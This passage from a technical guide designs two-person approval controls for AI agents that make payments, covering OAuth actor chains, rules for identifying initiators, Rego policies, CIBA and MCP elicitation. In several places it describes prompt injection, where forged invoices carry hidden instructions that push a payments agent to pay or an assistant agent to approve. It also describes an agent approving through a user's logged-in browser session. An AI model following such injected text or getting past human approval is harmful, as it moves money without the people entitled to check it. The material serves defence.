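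McGuinness's actor profile is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted. The first version is dated 30 April 2026 and expires on 1 November unless he renews it. Under this profile, a server that issues a new token can copy the names of earlier actors without independently authenticating them, so the recipient has to trust each server that handled the chain. His companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (2026), proposes an optional way to carry evidence about those earlier steps.

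Work on agents acting for users is at a similar stage. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed that a user's consent should name the specific agent and that the agent should authenticate itself when it collects the token. The draft expired in February 2026. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several existing extensions, including user consent and delegation over multiple steps. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has got further, since the IETF group on workload identity adopted the draft and has continued it under a new name.

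The OAuth group has had trouble keeping up with the proposals. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher used a language model to collect 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of them about delegation itself. He argued that representing agents requires more than a subject and one actor. The materials for the group's later meeting on 23 July still included presentations on use cases and gaps (IETF, 2026).

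Moving a user's identity between organizations is closer to standardization. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) reports that the IETF's steering group has approved a specification in which one company's authorization server confirms the original requester's identity to another company's server. It also describes transaction tokens, which carry a record of who initiated a transaction through a company's internal services. A proposed profile would remove internal details before that information reaches a partner. Alice's bank might therefore never receive the names of everyone involved, so her company should identify the initiators before the call leaves its systems.

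For now, a developer can rely on `sub` and nested `act` claims within one company and add `iss` and `sub_profile` to each actor. Any authorization server on the route could still drop part of the chain, so the developer needs to test each one.

### Cases that no token settles

A token has one subject and one linear chain of actors. Several people can shape a payment without appearing in that chain, and ordinary logs may not record them either. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events without consistently representing delegation or what the user intended. The company has to decide in advance whom to count as an initiator and record those people as the work happens.

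**Several people in a shared channel.** Suppose Alice posts the invoice in a finance channel, Carol supplies the supplier's new bank account, and Erin tells the agent to go ahead. The simplest rule is to treat the last speaker as the initiator. Erin gave the instruction that released the payment, and the chat platform identifies her account. But this rule leaves out Carol, who determined where the money goes. Alice can also easily abuse it by asking Erin to type "go ahead" and then approving the payment herself.

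Counting everyone who contributed closes that loophole, but it leaves fewer people who can approve. Bob, for example, could not approve the payment if he had answered a question about payment terms in the same channel. Someone could even draw a strict approver into the conversation so that the request goes to a more lenient one. A narrower rule might count only people whose messages affected the payment, but nobody can reliably tell which messages affected a language model's output, and the model's own account is not reliable evidence.

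It is better to count all contributors as initiators and keep the conversation small. The agent can open a separate thread for each payment and read only that thread, while likely approvers stay out of it. If the agent has read the whole channel, everyone whose messages it read should count as an initiator.

When a run is scheduled or triggered by an event, the system can count the owner of the automation as the initiator. That way it always has a name, and somebody is responsible for the automation. But suppose Dana has scheduled the agent to pay all invoices in a folder every Friday, and Alice put an invoice there on Wednesday. Dana would count as the initiator, perhaps without ever having seen the invoice, and Alice would be free to approve the payment.

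If the company counts the person who supplied the item or caused the event as the initiator, the initiator is Alice. This is closer to the purpose of maker-checker, but it doesn't work if the event came from outside the company, such as an invoice that a supplier emailed. The company should count the person behind the event, the schedule's owner, and anyone who has changed the schedule's instructions. It should also reassign schedules when employees leave, because if the only recorded initiator is a former employee, nobody who can still approve the payment is barred from doing so.

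When one person begins a task and another edits it, it can be unclear who initiated the call. Suppose Alice prepares the payment on Monday and Carol changes the bank account on Tuesday, before the agent submits it. Alice could count as an initiator because she decided to pay this supplier. Alternatively, Carol alone could count because she was the last person to accept the contents, like the clerk in Sandhu's example of a crossed-out signature. But then any trivial edit by Carol would allow Alice to approve the payment.

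Counting both as initiators rules out few approvers, because a task usually has far fewer editors than a channel has speakers. The rule also applies to a reviewer who corrects a request. If Bob changes the account number while reviewing a payment, he becomes an initiator, and somebody else must approve the corrected payment.

### How aiAuthZ links a call to a person's message

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a gateway that records who sent each message to an agent. The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Each user has a secret key, which the user's software uses to compute a signature over the user's identifier, the session's identifier, a hash of the message, a single-use random value, and the time. The gateway accepts the message only if the signature is correct, the time is within a set window (300 seconds by default),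 and the random value is new.

An accepted message becomes the session's active message for a limited period. The agent's software must include that message's identifier in each tool call. The gateway looks up the sender, whom Kodathala calls the active user, and applies that person's permissions. It doesn't accept a user identity supplied by the agent software. Text such as "Alice has approved this" in a document therefore doesn't change the identity attached to the call.

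Kodathala tested the gateway's policy logic on nine cases that he reconstructed from a study of failures in live agents. The logic blocked all nine, while a version that checked only each call's arguments blocked four. In the five cases that version missed, people impersonated someone with more authority. This is useful evidence for linking calls to authenticated senders, though he built both versions himself, and nine cases are too few to estimate how often the method would work elsewhere.

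The active user doesn't fully identify who initiated a payment. Kodathala defines the active user as the most recent verified sender, but the first verified message also ties the session to one person, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else. In the finance channel, Carol and Erin couldn't sign messages in Alice's session. The agent could still read Carol's bank details as ordinary text and make the payment with Alice as the only recorded user. Restricting the session to Alice prevents Carol from using Alice's permissions directly, but it doesn't create a record that Carol supplied the account.

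The gateway also doesn't check whether the active message asked for the call. Alice might write "thanks" just before the agent reads a forged invoice, and the resulting payment would carry her identity. Kodathala acknowledges that identity doesn't constrain an injected instruction that runs with the active user's authority. In his banking test from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools, the gateway blocked all seven calls that the attackers wanted. It relied on a list of known payees rather than identity, because the user and the injected instruction shared one account. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

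A scheduled run would have no recent message from a person. The gateway allows designated system identities, which could keep such a run working, but then the record again contains no human initiator.

Kodathala's signatures use a secret that both the user's software and the gateway hold. The gateway could therefore create a valid signature for a message that Alice never sent. He notes that the records prove authenticity to the operator but not to an outsider who distrusts the operator. If Dana runs the gateway, an auditor who distrusts her would need signatures made with private keys that only the users hold. The design still provides good evidence of who sent a message, as long as the company combines it with records of other contributors.

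### A procedure for finding the initiators

The software outside the model has to collect the names. A tool argument such as `requested_by` is unsuitable because the model writes it, possibly after reading a malicious document. For each call that may need approval, the PEP or a service it trusts can do the following:

1. Verify the token and collect every human in its subject and actor chain. Ignore `client_id` for this purpose.
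2. Find the task that produced the call, using an identifier that the agent's host assigned. Add everyone whose authenticated messages the agent read while working on that task.
3. Add anyone who created or edited the task. If a schedule or event started it, add the owner and editors of the schedule and the person behind the event.
4. Look up where the payee, account and amount came from. Add any employee who entered or last changed those values in the company's records.
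5. Match each account to a person in the company directory. If an account has no match, mark the set as incomplete instead of dropping the account.
6. If the set is empty or incomplete, do not use the normal approval route.

The fourth step needs a limit, since an agent may read documents with hundreds of past editors. Restricting it to the values in the call covers the changes that could redirect money. People outside the company are possible sources of fraud, but they belong in this set only if they could also act as approvers.

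For Alice's payment, the token lists Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor, so the first step yields Alice. The task contains only her messages, and nobody else edited it. However, the supplier's record shows that Carol changed the bank account the day before, so both she and Alice are initiators. Bob has not touched the invoice, the task or the account, so he is still a possible approver.

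Dana's case is different because her instructions to the agent affect every payment it makes. The company can permanently bar her from approving this agent's payments, so it doesn't need to check each task for her involvement.

The PEP can then include the result in its query to the PDP:

```json
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "user",
    "id": "alice@example.com",
    "properties": {
      "act": {
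        "iss": "https://login.example.com",
        "sub": "payments-agent",
        "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
      }
    }
  },
  "action": { "name": "invoke" },
  "resource": { "type": "tool", "id": "payments.pay" },
  "context": {
    "initiators": ["alice@example.com", "carol@example.com"]
  }
}
```

The query omits the payment's other arguments. The company added the `initiators` field, which the approval profile permits but does not define. The PDP should declare the field relevant to authorization, so that a PEP cannot remove Carol's name when it submits the request for approval. McGuinness specifies that two lists match only if their entries are in the same order, so the PEP should sort the names. If another person joins the task later, the lists will differ and the company will have to request approval again.

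If the set is empty, a check that the approver is not in it will accept everyone. Comparing the approver with the agent has the same fault. When the set is empty because of an error in the company's own configuration, for example because a developer used client credentials for an agent that works for logged-in users, the PEP should refuse the call. An approval would let the payment through without correcting the error.

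Some runs legitimately have no identifiable human initiator, such as when a machine's alert starts an urgent repair. The company can send the approval requests for these calls to someone outside the team that owns the agent, because the people who configure and operate it are most likely to have initiated them. It must also exclude everyone who is allowed to give the agent instructions. Otherwise, if Dana's engineering team owned the payments agent, Alice would count as an outsider and could be asked to approve the call.

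## Checking that the approver is a different, entitled person

The company has identified Alice and Carol as the initiators of the €48,000 payment and now has to compare them with whoever approves it. An approval comes from an account, so the company must work out which person used that account. It must also check that this person is allowed to approve a payment of this size. The receptionist, for example, is a different person from Alice but shouldn't be able to release €48,000.

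### The rule

Let person(a) be the one human who uses account a. It is undefined if the directory has no match for the account or if several people share it. Let I(c) be the set of people who initiated call c. An approval of c from account a is valid only if:

1. person(a) is defined, and that person gave the approval themselves;
2. I(c) is complete and not empty;
3. person(a) is not in I(c);
4. person(a) currently has authority to approve the action in c at the amount in c.

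In Rego, the policy language used earlier for the "escalate" verdict, the rule might look like this:

```rego
package payment_approval

default approved := false

approved if {
    is_array(input.initiators)
    count(input.initiators) > 0
    input.initiators_complete == true
    count(eligible_people) >= data.required_approvers
}

eligible_people contains person if {
    some id in input.approver_accounts
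    account := data.accounts[id]
    account.kind == "personal"
    person := account.person
    not person in input.initiators

    is_number(input.amount)
    some grant in data.authority[person]
    grant.tool == input.tool
    input.amount <= grant.limit
}
```

The approval service fills in `approver_accounts` after the approvers have logged in. The other inputs come from the bound request and the procedure for finding initiators, never from the model. The company's directory and its list of signing limits supply the data:

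```json
{
  "required_approvers": 1,
  "accounts": {
    "alice":         { "kind": "personal", "person": "alice@example.com" },
    "alice-admin":   { "kind": "personal", "person": "alice@example.com" },
    "bob":           { "kind": "personal", "person": "bob@example.com" },
    "bob-assistant": { "kind": "agent",    "person": "bob@example.com" },
    "finance-desk":  { "kind": "shared" }
  },
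  "authority": {
    "bob@example.com": [
      { "tool": "payments.pay", "limit": 100000 }
    ]
  }
}
```

Several lines guard against malformed input. The `count` line rejects an empty list of initiators. The `is_array` line rejects a single address that a PEP sent as plain text instead of a list. Without it, Alice would count as absent from the initiators even if the address were hers. Rego ranks a null amount below every number, so without `is_number` a payment with no amount would fall within anyone's limit.

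### Who may approve Alice's payment

| Candidate | Person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, from her administrator account | Alice | Refused, because she is an initiator |
| Bob | Bob | Accepted |
| Alice, as Bob's deputy during his holiday | Alice | Refused, because she is still an initiator |
| Dana | Dana | Refused, because she has no authority to approve payments |
| Bob's assistant agent, answering for him | Bob | Refused, because the account belongs to an agent |

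Bob passes because he is not an initiator and has a limit of €100,000. If his limit were €25,000, the policy would refuse him, whereas a check on job titles alone would still accept him as finance manager.

When Bob makes Alice his deputy, the company adds his limit to her entry under `authority`. She can then approve other people's payments, but not her own. The software has to compare the person who clicked with the initiators. If it records Alice's approval as Bob's and compares Bob instead, she could approve her own payment. Alice's payment can go to another deputy or to Bob's manager.

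The reverse case is less obvious. Suppose Bob asks the agent for a payment and Erin, another clerk, approves it as his deputy. They are different people, but Bob lent Erin the authority and so chose who would check his payment. A company that objects to this can add two lines at the end of the second rule:

```rego
    source := object.get(grant, "deputy_for", person)
    not source in input.initiators
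```

The source is the person who lent the authority, or the approver if nobody did.

Reasonable policies differ on whether Dana, who deployed the agent, may approve its actions. McGuinness mentions the agent's deployment owner as a possible recipient of approval requests, and Dana is probably the best judge of whether the agent should restart a server. The company can let her approve such technical actions when someone else requested them, but bar her from approving this agent's payments.

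Suppose Frank, a junior clerk with a €50,000 limit, reports to Alice. He would pass the check, but Alice writes his appraisal and he may find it hard to refuse her. A large finance department can easily exclude everyone who reports to an initiator. In an office of four people, doing so might leave nobody to approve, and the firm may prefer to accept Frank's approval and have the owner check it later.

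If the company requires two approvals, it has to say whether Alice's request counts as one. The dual-authorization control in NIST's catalog doesn't specify this. Kraken's rule is clearer because it counts distinct approvers and always excludes the initiator. Setting `required_approvers` to 2 here likewise requires two people besides Alice. Because `eligible_people` is a set of people, Bob counts once even if he approves from two accounts. Bob and his deputy Erin would count as two, even though both used Bob's authority. A company that wants two independent sources of authority would have to count those sources as well as the people.

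### Keeping the list of people accurate

The rule depends on linking every account, including administrator, chat and contractor accounts, to the right person's record. A personnel system is usually the best source for these records because it should have one for each employee. The example identifies people by email address because addresses are easy to read, but employee numbers are safer because a company may reassign a former employee's address. A contractor who later joins the staff may have two records, and the policy would then treat her as two people.

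A shared login doesn't identify the person using it. If the finance team uses "finance-desk" for an old banking portal, an approval from that account could have come from Alice, so the policy refuses it. When someone starts a payment from the shared login, the company should count everyone who knows the password as an initiator. If it can't list them all, it should mark the set of initiators as incomplete.

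Anyone who can edit these records can get around the rule. If Alice controlled the directory, she could invent an employee, link a spare account to him and give him a signing limit. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an Internet-Draft on signed evidence of approvals, describes the same danger with approvers' signing keys. A service operator that controls the directory can register its own key under an approver's name, even though it cannot forge that approver's signature. If the operator runs the directory, the draft requires an administrator of the organization or a group of existing approvers to sign each new entry.

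Kraken protects its approval policies in a similar way. Once a client organization locks the policy for a workflow, any change to that policy needs independent approval, even if the organization's owner proposes it. The company in the example should require a second person to approve changes to person records, account links and signing limits. Otherwise Alice could bypass the payment control by changing one of them without review.

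### Agents and programs as approvers

Bob may have an assistant agent that answers routine messages for him. If the agent uses its own account to approve a tool call, the policy rejects the approval because the account's kind is "agent". But if it works in a browser where Bob is already logged in, the approval comes from the account "bob" and looks the same as his own. The approval service should ask for something the agent cannot provide, such as a fingerprint or PIN on Bob's phone. This step-up authentication can establish that Bob was there, but it isn't a substitute for requiring a second person.

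An assistant is also an unreliable approver, because the request may include text from Alice or a forged invoice. Instructions hidden in that text could cause the assistant to approve the request, just as they could cause the payments agent to pay.

Bob may have told his assistant to approve only invoices that match a purchase order. That rule may be sensible, but it belongs in the PDP's policy, where colleagues can review it and the log will show an automatic permission. Recording the assistant's approval as "approved by Bob" would mislead an auditor.

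Some systems allow automated approvers by design, as the approval profile, AARP, does. BeyondTrust's *Approval workflows*, part of the documentation for an access-request product, describes how third-party code can act as the approver. If Alice can edit such a program or its instructions, she can approve her own payment through it. If no initiator can influence the program, it may be a useful independent check, but it is still not a second person. When policy requires a human approver, the approval service must be able to tell a person from a program.

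BeyondTrust also describes a rule that would be dangerous for payments. When a member of the group that approves access requests submits one for another user, the system approves that step automatically. This saves Bob a second click when he requests access for a new employee, because he has already decided that the employee needs it. With payments, it would let an approver submit a transfer for Alice and release it at the same time.

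In Oracle's *Advanced Access Requests Can't Be Approved by the Requester*, an approver can view a request they submitted, for themselves or for somebody else, but cannot act on it. This is a better model for payments than letting requesters approve what they submitted, but when an agent submits the request, the system also has to exclude everyone the agent was acting for.

### Where to run the check

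The PEP is a poor place for the full check. It usually doesn't have the approver's identity, and McGuinness forbids the approval service to disclose approvers' identities to callers who lack permission to see them. Even if it did, the company would have to keep the directory and the signing limits available to every PEP. A PEP can still refuse a call when the set of initiators is empty or incomplete.

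The approval service is better placed to make this check because approvers log in to it. If Alice tries to approve, it can refuse her immediately and leave the request open for Bob. It can also explain the refusal to her, so she is less likely to report a fault.

AARP makes this service responsible for checking eligibility. The check in section 21.2.2 covers self-approval, delegated authority, separation of duties, ownership rules and conflicts of interest. An ineligible person's approval must not count unless local policy explicitly allows the exception and the exception is recorded for audit.

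Section 21.2.2 doesn't mention or exempt automated approvers, and the profile's introduction allows them, so the natural reading is that the service must check their eligibility too. A more serious limitation is that the organization writes the restrictions, so a service with no rule against self-approval could arguably comply with AARP and still accept Alice as the approver. A buyer should ask a vendor to demonstrate that the product refuses self-approval instead of relying on a claim that it supports the profile.

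The PDP can repeat the check when the PEP asks for a new decision after approval. This would catch an approval service that compared accounts instead of people, or an approver whose authority ended after he approved. But the PDP needs to know who the approver was, and Draft 1 of June 2026 does not guarantee that it will. The minimum approval record does not include the approver. It includes the identifiers of the approval and its task; the approved subject, resource and action; the requester and client; the status; the relevant times; and any revocation.

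A deployment can add the name in `approval.state`, a field that the approval service fills in and the PEP must pass on unchanged. The decoded contents might include:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://approvals.example.com",
  "aud": "https://pdp.example.com",
  "approval_id": "apr_5MD81X",
  "approvers": [
    { "account": "bob", "person": "bob@example.com" }
  ]
}
```

The approval service has to sign this value so that the PEP cannot change Alice's name to Bob's. A signature doesn't hide the contents, so a company that wants to keep the approver's name from the PEP must also encrypt the value. Alternatively, the service can keep the name in its own records and let the PDP look it up with the approval's identifier.

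The same Rego policy can run in both places. For large payments, the company should check in the approval service, so that the right person can still respond, and again in the PDP. The second check relies on the approval service for the approver's name, so an attacker who controls that service could supply a false one. To guard against this, the PDP would need evidence signed with a key that only Bob holds.

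### What existing systems compare

An approval system may prohibit self-approval and still compare the approver with the wrong identity. Netresearch's *ADR-172* (2026) records a design decision for an extension that runs agents inside TYPO3, a website management system. Previously, the person who started an agent could approve its changes to the site. On 14 August 2026, the company added the setting `require_second_approver`. When it is on, the system refuses approval from the backend user it recorded as the initiator. The run stays open, so a colleague can still approve it.

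The setting is off by default, and administrators turn it on separately for each agent configuration. Netresearch rejected a single setting for the whole installation because an agent that writes to pages carries a different risk from one that only reads them. Administrators are not exempt for runs they started. The person who started a run may still refuse it, because a refusal never executes the pending call. Blocking the refusal would leave the run waiting even though that person wants to end it.

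The check compares accounts, not people, so someone who starts a run can approve it from a second entitled account. If Alice and Bob share a login, the system rejects Bob's approval of a run that Alice started, even though he is a second person. A run started by a service account has the initiator number 0, which matches no approver. Netresearch reasons that the two-person rule constrains humans, while other permissions limit machine callers. That makes sense for a nightly maintenance job, but if Alice could start her payment through a service account, she could also approve it.

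Schrock's draft has a stricter rule with a similar gap. The initiator of an action must not approve it, and if there are several approvers, they must all be distinct. Automated tools check these properties in formal models of the protocol. But the draft defines the initiator as the entity that proposes the action, typically an AI agent, and its example uses the identifier "agent-recon-7". Alice's identifier as an approver will never match the agent's, so she can approve her own payment without violating the rule.

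The draft also requires the system that verifies the evidence to get the list of approvers independently, from current policy or an authorization server, which can close this gap. A list from whoever presents the approvals is not sufficient, even if every signature is valid. The company can therefore leave Alice and Carol off the list for this payment. If any information required for the check is unavailable, the result is "indeterminate", which does not count as a pass.

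Schrock also requires implementers to publish tests for self-approval and for one human approving twice. An implementation can pass them only if its directory links each identifier to the human behind it, because the draft leaves that identification to whoever runs the directory.

GitHub comes closer to identifying the responsible person, because under its rule for Copilot, the required approval can't come from the user who asked for the pull request. In its list of safeguards for the agent, GitHub says this user cannot approve the pull request, but in its instructions for reviewers, it says the user can approve it and the approval won't count.

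The safeguard extends to automations, which run the agent on a schedule or in response to an event. GitHub attributes their work to the person who created the automation, and that person cannot approve it. Suppose Dana creates an automation that responds to new issues, and Erin opens an issue asking for a change. The documented rule bars Dana from approving the resulting work but doesn't mention Erin, who asked for it. It is also unclear whether the rule bars a developer who comments on an existing pull request to ask Copilot for a revision. GitHub marks that developer as a co-author of the resulting change, but the rule is about the person who asked for the pull request. A company that relies on this control should test both cases.

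A newer feature lets a program supply the approval. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let Copilot's review tool submit approvals that count toward the required number. The feature is off by default, and repository administrators can restrict it to particular files. Five days before announcing this, GitHub (2026) extended the review tool to pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent. The announcement of the approval feature does not say whether Copilot's approval counts on code the coding agent wrote.

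If Copilot's approval does count, a developer could ask one part of Copilot for a change, get an approval from another part and merge the code herself. GitHub says that a human must review and merge the agent's draft pull requests, but that human could be the developer who asked for the change. A repository that needs a second person should keep automated approvals off, or allow them only for files where one person's review is enough.

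### Emergencies and organizations with one approver

In an emergency, people may ask for an exception to the rule. An AARP request can include an `emergency` field, but McGuinness treats this as a signal to the approval process, not as permission. He recommends asking for a justification, keeping any access as short as practical, notifying the owners or security staff, and reviewing the use afterwards. Alice's request can take a faster route, but someone else still has to approve it.

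Some companies will also want a way to act when no approver can respond. If Alice may make an urgent payment alone, the log should record it as an emergency exception with no second approval, and should not list Alice as the approver. Someone outside the set of initiators should review the payment later, so that nobody approves their own payment after the fact.

This problem is permanent in an organization with only one eligible approver. If Bob is the only approver and asks for a payment himself, nobody can approve it. Kraken tries to prevent this by checking each policy when an administrator saves it. It rejects the policy if a workflow needs one approval and the only member who can approve can also initiate requests. But it does not yet repeat the check when an organization deactivates a member, so an employee's departure can leave requests waiting.

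Netresearch accepts that turning on its setting without a second entitled person will leave runs stuck. Developers may first notice this in the extension's test area, the Playground, where the person who starts a run is always the one trying to complete it. The system blocks the attempt and shows a message that someone else must release the run from the approval inbox. A developer who mistakes this for a bug might turn the control off.

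Oracle's *Request and assign the Approver role* advises giving the role to more than one user or to someone who would not submit requests. A small company could appoint a director or an outside accountant. It should also count the eligible approvers for each payment, since a company with three approvers may have none eligible if two of them initiated the payment and the third's limit is too low. The approval service can notify Alice that there is no eligible approver as soon as she makes the request. It must never let an initiator approve the payment because nobody else is available.

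### Tests

A company should run these tests with the software and accounts it will actually use, and check whether the payment reached the payment service, because a message on the screen isn't enough evidence of a refusal. The company also needs a control test in which Bob approves Alice's payment and the money moves, because a system that refuses everyone would pass every test in the table. Unless a row says otherwise, the payment is for €48,000 and needs one approval.

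| Setup | Expected refusal | Symptom if the check is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for the payment and approves it from her usual account | The service refuses Alice and leaves the request open for Bob | The log shows Alice as both initiator and approver |
| Alice approves from her administrator account | The service refuses because both accounts belong to Alice | The log shows two accounts, but the directory links them to one person |
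| The agent uses its own login, and the list of initiators is empty | The PEP refuses the call before anyone can approve it | Every entitled approver passes, including the person who asked |
| The directory cannot match one initiator's account to a person | The normal approval route refuses the call because the set is incomplete | The system drops the unknown account, and its owner can approve |
| Alice approves as Bob's deputy | The service refuses because Alice is still an initiator | The log lists Bob as the approver while he was on holiday |
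| Bob asks for a payment and Erin approves as his deputy, where the company forbids this | The service refuses because Erin's authority comes from Bob | Bob's payments regularly go to deputies whom he chose |
| An approver with a €25,000 limit approves the payment | The service refuses because the payment exceeds the limit | Anyone with the right job title can approve any amount |
| Bob's assistant agent tries to approve, first from its own account and then through Bob's open browser session | The service refuses the agent's account, and asks for a fingerprint or PIN in the browser session | Approvals arrive within seconds, including when Bob is asleep |
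| Alice asks for the payment, and somebody approves from the shared "finance-desk" login | The service refuses because it cannot identify one person | Nobody can tell from the log who approved |
| The payment needs two approvals, and Bob approves from two accounts | The service counts one person and keeps waiting | The payment goes through with two account names and one approver |
| The agent's request names Alice's administrator account as the required approver | The service ignores the suggestion and refuses that account | The agent's choice appears in the list of permitted approvers |
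| Alice creates a new approver, or raises someone's limit, without a second person | The directory or policy system refuses the change | A new approver appears shortly before approving Alice's payment |
| Policy requires a human, and a program returns "approved" | The service refuses to count the program's result | The approval record has a program's name and no person |
| Alice marks the request as an emergency and tries to approve it | The service refuses Alice and sends the request to the emergency approver | Payments marked as emergencies have no second name |
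| Bob is the only eligible approver and asks for the payment himself | The service refuses Bob and reports that nobody is eligible | The system skips the approval or sends the request back to Bob |

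## Getting the request to the second person

Bob is entitled to approve Alice's €48,000 payment, but somebody has to ask him. Most agent products can already ask a person for approval. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 had run-time approval, in which the agent pauses until a person allows or rejects an action.

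The survey compares these approvals on six points: what the person approves, how fine-grained the approvals are, what triggers them, which answers are possible, how the product limits the number of prompts, and how much information it displays. It doesn't record who approves, although for written policies it records whether the author is a developer, an end user, an administrator or a security expert. The survey therefore doesn't show how many of the 15 products that ask someone for approval can ask a second person.

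This omission makes sense because Wang and colleagues want to know whether an agent's action matches what its user intended, and the user is the best authority on that. In maker-checker, Bob also has to review Alice's intention. A company that wants to reuse an existing approval channel should therefore find out who answers the requests sent through it.

### Four conditions for a usable channel

A channel is suitable for Alice's payment only if:

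1. the approver logs in separately, with a credential that only they can use;
2. the agent has no credential that could submit the answer;
3. neither the agent nor an initiator chooses the approver;
4. the payment stays blocked if nobody answers.

An emailed "Approve" link that works without a login fails the first condition, because Alice could click it if Bob forwarded the message to her. It also fails the second condition if the agent can read Bob's mailbox.

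The third condition matters even when every possible approver is eligible. Alice could tell the agent to ask whichever manager reads least carefully, or a forged invoice could contain an instruction to do so. The approval service should choose from the eligible people and ignore any name the agent suggests. The fourth condition matters because a system that automatically approved unanswered requests after a deadline would only delay Alice's payment, and she could submit it when she knew Bob was away.

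### Step-up authentication

Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, define how a service can refuse a call because the user's login is too weak or too old. One of their examples is a shop that requires a stronger login for purchases above a threshold. This resembles the company's €10,000 rule closely enough that a developer might choose the protocol for Alice's payment. The payment service would respond to the agent's call with:

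```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  error_description="A recent fingerprint login is required",
  acr_values="urn:example:fingerprint", max_age="60"
```

The `acr_values` parameter lists the acceptable kinds of login, and `max_age` sets the maximum number of seconds since the user last actively logged in. The agent's software sends both values to the authorization server through the user's browser. After Alice provides her fingerprint, the server issues a new access token that records the kind of login in `acr` and its time in `auth_time`. The software then repeats the call with this token. Renewing a token doesn't change `acr` or `auth_time`, so an agent running overnight can't satisfy the challenge by itself.

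The challenge has no parameter for naming a second person, and the login page opens in Alice's browser. If Bob logged in there, the new token would have him as its subject, assuming the software accepted a change of user. The payment would then appear to be Bob's request, and the service would still have only one person's name.

The protocol is more useful for checking Bob's login. When he presses "Approve", the approval service can require a fingerprint login from the last minute, which makes it harder for someone else to use a session he left open.

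### CIBA

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) can reach someone who isn't at the computer where the request begins. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer. The teller's software, called the client, sends a request to the OpenID provider, the server that handles logins. The provider contacts the customer, often on a smartphone.

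An agent could use CIBA to ask Bob. The request below omits the agent's own authentication and shows the parameters in readable form:

```text
POST /bc-authorize

scope            = openid payments:create
login_hint       = bob@example.com
binding_message  = W4SCT
requested_expiry = 300
```

The `login_hint` identifies the person to ask. The client may instead send a `login_hint_token` or an ID token from an earlier login, but it must send exactly one of the three.

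The provider immediately returns an identifier for the request and its lifetime in seconds. In poll mode, the client checks for a result, waiting at least five seconds between attempts unless the provider specifies another interval. It receives `authorization_pending` until Bob responds, or `slow_down` if it must poll less often. `access_denied` means Bob refused, and `expired_token` means the request expired. A client can also register for ping mode, in which the provider notifies it that a result is ready, or push mode, in which the provider sends the result directly.

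The `binding_message` should appear on both devices, so the person can confirm that the prompt belongs to the transaction in front of them. A bank customer can compare the code on the phone with the one on the teller's screen. Bob can't see Alice's screen, so he can't check "W4SCT" against it unless she calls him. Some providers also leave no room to describe the payment. Ping Identity's PingOne service limits the message to eight characters.

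CIBA has an optional defense against unwanted prompts, a secret `user_code` that the client must request from the user each time. This works when the user is present, like a customer at a teller's desk, but Bob would have to give his code to Alice or her agent, which would defeat its purpose.

If Bob agrees, the agent receives an ID token identifying him and an access token for the permissions he granted. Access tokens don't have to be readable, but this one might contain:

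```json
{
  "sub": "bob@example.com",
  "client_id": "payments-agent",
  "scope": "payments:create"
}
```

The agent needed approval for one payment but now has a token that lets it create payments as Bob. The token doesn't contain the supplier or the amount, so the agent could use it for a different payment until it expires. The provider may also issue a refresh token, which would let the agent get more access tokens.

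This token also no longer contains Alice's name. If the agent submits her payment with it, a PEP that takes the initiator from the subject will record Bob as the initiator, and Alice could then approve her own payment.

CIBA works better if the approval service is the client. The service chooses Bob, requests only the `openid` scope, and checks that the ID token identifies him. It then stores his approval and discards the access token, which gives no permission to make payments. The agent never receives a token that lets it act as Bob.

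### How CIBA differs from AARP

When the OpenID Foundation announced AARP, the profile for requestable denials, it described AARP as doing for authorization prerequisites what CIBA does for authentication approval. In both, software sends a request through a standard interface and gets the result later, while the person responds elsewhere. AARP extends this pattern to other things a policy may require.

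McGuinness, who wrote AARP, argues that CIBA solves a different problem. CIBA issues a token after a user authenticates and consents. An agent blocked by a policy may already have a valid token, and another login wouldn't change the policy decision.

McGuinness's example is a support agent that investigates a billing problem for an engineer and traces it to a restricted payment log. Authenticating the engineer again doesn't settle whether the investigation should include that log. Under AARP, somebody decides that question, and the PDP takes the answer into account when it makes a new decision. McGuinness would still use CIBA to get a fresh login or a user's consent.

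These positions are largely compatible, since the Foundation compares how the two exchanges work and McGuinness compares their results. If the CIBA request goes to Bob, McGuinness's point about authenticating the same user again doesn't apply. But his objection to ending with a token becomes stronger, because the agent would receive Bob's authority as well as Bob's answer.

AARP standardizes how the PEP sends a request to the approval service, but leaves that service to choose and contact the approver. The company could therefore use AARP between the PEP and the approval service, and CIBA between that service and Bob.

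### MCP elicitation

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between an agent's software, called the client, and the servers that provide tools. Its elicitation feature lets a server request information from a person during a tool call. A payment server could use it to request an approval.

In the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, servers request information from users "through the client" (Model Context Protocol, *Elicitation*, 2025). The July 2026 specification lets a server ask "a user" while processing a client's request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Neither phrase specifies which user, but the question goes to the client, which for this payment is the software Alice is using.

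The July revision tied the question more closely to the original call. The server now returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client sends the answer when it retries the call (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). Descope, a vendor of login software, notes that every prompt now traces back to something the user started, which removes one way to phish users. This protects Alice, but it makes elicitation a poor way to reach Bob, who hasn't started anything. The answer also arrives in the client's request, so the server can't tell from the answer alone whether a person gave it or the agent's software filled it in.

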